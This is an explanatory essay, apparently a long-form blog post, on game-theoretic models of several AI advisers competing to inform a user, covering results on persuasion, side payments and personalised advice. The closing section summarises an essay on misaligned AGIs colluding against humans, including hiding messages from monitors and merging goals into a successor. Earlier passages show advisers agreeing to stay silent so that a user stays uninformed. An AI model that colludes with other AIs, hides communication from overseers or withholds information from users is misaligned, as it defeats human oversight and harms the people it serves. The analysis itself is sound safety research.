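If the patient doesn't know that C is best, she picks A or B at random. If only A's and B's advisers are present, each expects a payoff of 0.55 if she stays uninformed and 0.5 if she learns about C, so neither tells her. C's adviser does tell her, because this raises its payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. The average of all three advisers' values is exactly 0.1 above the patient's value for every drug. The constant c removes this difference, so ε is zero.

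In Sornwanee's model, adding a third debater makes every debater lie because the patient gives more weight to an answer that more debaters support. The patient in Collina and colleagues' model, by contrast, correctly interprets everything she hears, so two advisers can't outweigh a third just by outnumbering it.

The condition might also hold because developers aim for the right goal and miss it in random directions, but this requires many more than three AIs. With ten actions and ten possible sets of facts, the paper's formula requires 415 advisers for 95 percent confidence that ε is at most 0.1. The formula is cautious and gives every adviser the same weight, but it also assumes that their errors are independent, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

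To test how well weighted averages can work, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase a prompt 100 times, used each version to score 1,000 ethical scenarios, and compared the scores with those from the original prompt. They did the same for movies, with people's average ratings as the target. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version for ethics and about 75 percent lower for movies. It used only about 18 of the 100 versions for ethics and 26 for movies. An equally weighted average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single version.

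Another experiment used survey questions on political and cultural issues, with nine language models as the advisers. Weighted combinations of the models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved with more models.

These tests measured average errors, whereas ε is the largest error. A combination could fit well on average and still be far off on the one decision where the advisers want to mislead the patient. However, the proof needs a good fit only for the outcomes that occur in equilibrium or that would follow from perfectly aligned advice.

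### Choosing a single adviser

In another version of the model, the patient evaluates all the advisers and talks only to the one that would help her most. She is again guaranteed at least U* − 2ε. If she were getting less, any adviser could win her over by adopting the perfectly aligned policy, and the outcome would be the same whichever adviser did so. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The guarantee now holds even if aligned advice would not make her best choice completely clear.

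Advisers still care what the user does when she rejects them. So an adviser may offer her better advice to stop her from following a rival whose bias it dislikes, even if it gains nothing from being chosen.

Gradwohl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), where two senders are enough to make the chosen one fully informative. But Collina and colleagues point out that this result depends on senders being unsure of each other's preferences, and on some chance that any given sender is perfectly aligned. The weighted-average condition doesn't require either assumption.

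Collina and colleagues simulated this version with up to six advisers, using two invented sets of preferences and one based on movie ratings. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's utility never fell below the theoretical limit and was usually higher. Adding a second adviser significantly improved her worst result in most cases, and adding more tended to improve it further. The researchers calculated the advisers' best strategies, so the simulation doesn't show whether language models would find them.

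Another guarantee covers a patient who sometimes makes mistakes but is more likely to choose better options. It assumes that she honestly reports her beliefs in every round of conversation and that her information overlaps with the advisers' in a certain way. The guarantee is far from practical because, with two options, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth 99 percent of the time.

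### When the advisers can pay each other

The proof of Theorem 1 considers what each adviser could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If advisers can make binding deals and transfer value, an adviser that would gain by telling the truth may gain more by accepting payment to stay silent. Collina and colleagues don't model such payments, but we can add them to the first example, where the drugs are worth 0.50 and 0.55 to the patient.

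Hiding B's advantage is worth 0.25 to adviser 1 and costs adviser 2 0.35. Adviser 1 can't offer enough to buy adviser 2's silence, so the patient learns the truth. Now add a third adviser with the same preferences as adviser 1. Together, advisers 1 and 3 gain 0.50 from silence, so they can pay adviser 2 more than the 0.35 it loses. If each pays 0.20, all three advisers gain:

| | Patient learns about B | Silence, before payment | Silence, after payment |
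|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Adviser 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Adviser 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Patient | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Theorem 1 still holds after adviser 3 joins, because weights of ½, ½ and 0 reproduce the patient's utility exactly. If the advisers acted separately, adviser 2 would still tell her about B. We can choose any weights that work for the theorem, but whether a side deal is profitable depends on the advisers' total gain, which counts each adviser equally. Adding an adviser can therefore make a side deal profitable even though the competitive guarantee still holds.

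The three drug companies' advisers don't have this problem. Their values add up to three times the patient's plus a constant, so any deal that hurts her also reduces what they have to share. The same is true of the two lawyers, who would do best to tell the judge the truth if they could pay each other. A patient worried about side deals should therefore check that her advisers' biases cancel when she gives each adviser equal weight. A third adviser with adviser 2's bias would have raised the payment needed to buy silence.

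As in Tirole's model, she is also safer if side payments lose value in transfer. Here the deal fails if less than 70 percent of each payment reaches adviser 2. But adviser 1 could offer a favour instead of money, such as keeping quiet about a different drug. The commitments the theorem relies on may also help the advisers enforce their deal, because each can inspect the others' fixed policies before paying.

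### Competition against collusion

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) explains more generally why competition tends to reveal information. Any one sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take any of it away, so an outcome is not an equilibrium if any sender would prefer a more informative one.

"Competition in Persuasion" compares three ways to increase competition: having senders act separately instead of colluding, adding senders, and making the senders' interests less aligned. Because there are usually many equilibria, the paper compares whole sets of possible outcomes. None of the three changes makes the set less informative.

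A third sender also can't hide information that two opposing senders would reveal. The receiver learns everything in every equilibrium if some of the senders are in a zero-sum game with each other and their payoffs respond strongly enough to her beliefs. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Ravindran and Cui prove a similar result for any number of senders with opposed interests. Collina and colleagues note that the condition for this result can't hold in a standard model if there are more possible sets of facts than actions, as there usually would be for a patient choosing between two drugs.

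Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that senders can run any experiment for free and prove what they find. Ravindran and Cui acknowledge that competition may reduce disclosure under other assumptions. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers advisers who each know only part of the truth and care only about whether the receiver picks their product.

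Suppose drugs A and B each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, and each adviser knows only about its own drug. If both advisers are honest, the patient takes A when only A works and half the time when both work, which is 25.5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that A's adviser also recommends A in three sevenths of the cases where it doesn't work. The patient then takes A whenever A's adviser recommends it and B doesn't work, which is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the advisers are rivals.

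She can fix this by announcing in advance that she will take a drug only if she is certain it works. If A's adviser exaggerated, its recommendations could no longer make her certain, so it does best to be honest. Teja and colleagues prove that with two advisers, a suitable commitment always makes honesty an equilibrium and gives her the best possible result. They also give conditions under which this works with more than two advisers.

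### When the same AIs advise many people

An AI adviser usually has many users, who may want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case and find that the outcome depends on whether an AI can give different people different advice.

Suppose two patients each need to know which of 100 treatments is right for a condition they share. The right treatment is worth 0.9 to each of them, a wrong one nothing, and a safe fallback 0.01. Two AIs know the answer but have these preferences:

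| | Patient 1 gets the right treatment | Patient 2 gets the right treatment | Patient 1 uses the fallback | Patient 2 uses the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 gains | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| AI 2 gains | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

If each AI must treat both patients alike, there is an equilibrium in which neither AI reveals anything. Both patients use the fallback, and each AI gets 2/3. An AI that revealed the answer would get only 1/3, because it would inform both patients.

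With personalised advice, AI 1 can inform only patient 1 and AI 2 can inform only patient 2, so both patients get the right treatment. Collina and colleagues prove that under a version of the weighted-average condition, personalised competition gives every user close to what a perfectly aligned AI could offer, based on the information the relevant AIs share. Only some of the AIs need to meet the condition, so a third AI with other goals doesn't weaken the guarantee if it acts alone.

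But in this example, each AI gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Both would gain by agreeing to keep quiet, even without side payments. Personalisation therefore puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma that helps the patients only as long as the AIs don't find a way to cooperate with each other.

AIs that give everyone the same advice can still be reliable under a stronger condition, in which each AI's utility is a weighted average of its users' utilities. Each AI then has a reason to reveal everything it knows, if it can. But if even one new user joins and an AI gains enough from keeping that user ignorant, it may withhold information from everyone. With personalised advice, existing users keep their guarantee.

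Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the AIs. The weaker condition held approximately, and the fit improved with more models. Errors were about 40 percent larger for the stronger condition. A single model met it poorly for many groups, but adding one or two more models helped a great deal.

### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

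Some people hope to control very capable AIs by playing them against each other, even if none of them shares human goals. An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this would fail. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with a broad range of human-level abilities or better.)

The essay begins with three ways superintelligent AIs might cooperate without trusting each other. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and act on a deal they had never discussed. They might inspect each other's code and build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. Or they might hide messages in ordinary text. If humans rewarded one AI for exposing such messages, the first message it read might persuade it to change sides.

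The essay's main argument is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with weaker ones. For example, a tribe might try to play two rival colonial powers against each other by offering one of them help in trapping the other. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and each uses the offer as leverage in their other disputes. The intended victim learns of the plan and makes a better counter-offer than the tribe could. The tribe is shut out of the talks that matter, even though the powers still hate each other.

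A commenter replies that colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies, and that a people's choice of ally could matter a lot. The essay's author asks how often the colonised ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter doesn't say they generally did, but thinks such choices help explain why the Cherokee fared better than the Pequot.

The commenter also rejects the assumption that all the AIs would be completely misaligned. Partially aligned AIs might form a coalition around the human interests they share, and the others might unite against them.

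The weighted-average condition helps explain this disagreement. If humans and AIs are dividing a fixed amount of resources, and each AI wants only its own share, the humans' share is the total minus what the AIs take. The AIs' utilities would therefore need negative weights, which the condition doesn't allow. Adding a third AI of this kind, or any number of them, doesn't help. The drug advisers are different because they all want the patient to get better treatment, other things being equal.

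The same is true of the successor the AIs might build. If the condition held and they used the right weights, the successor's goals would match those of humans. But the AIs would probably choose the weights according to their bargaining power.

Another commenter objects that software services don't work like the AIs in the essay. A service receives a request, answers it and discards it. An AI that runs this way wouldn't know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and it might have no spare computing time for plotting. The commenter thinks this would make collusion much harder, though it isn't foolproof.

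Cahyono found that collusion ended when both partners lost their memories, which gives this reply some support. But many AI agents now keep notes, share records and work together on long tasks. Collina and colleagues expect their model to fit less well as AIs retain more between conversations, because the model assumes each adviser's policy stays fixed.
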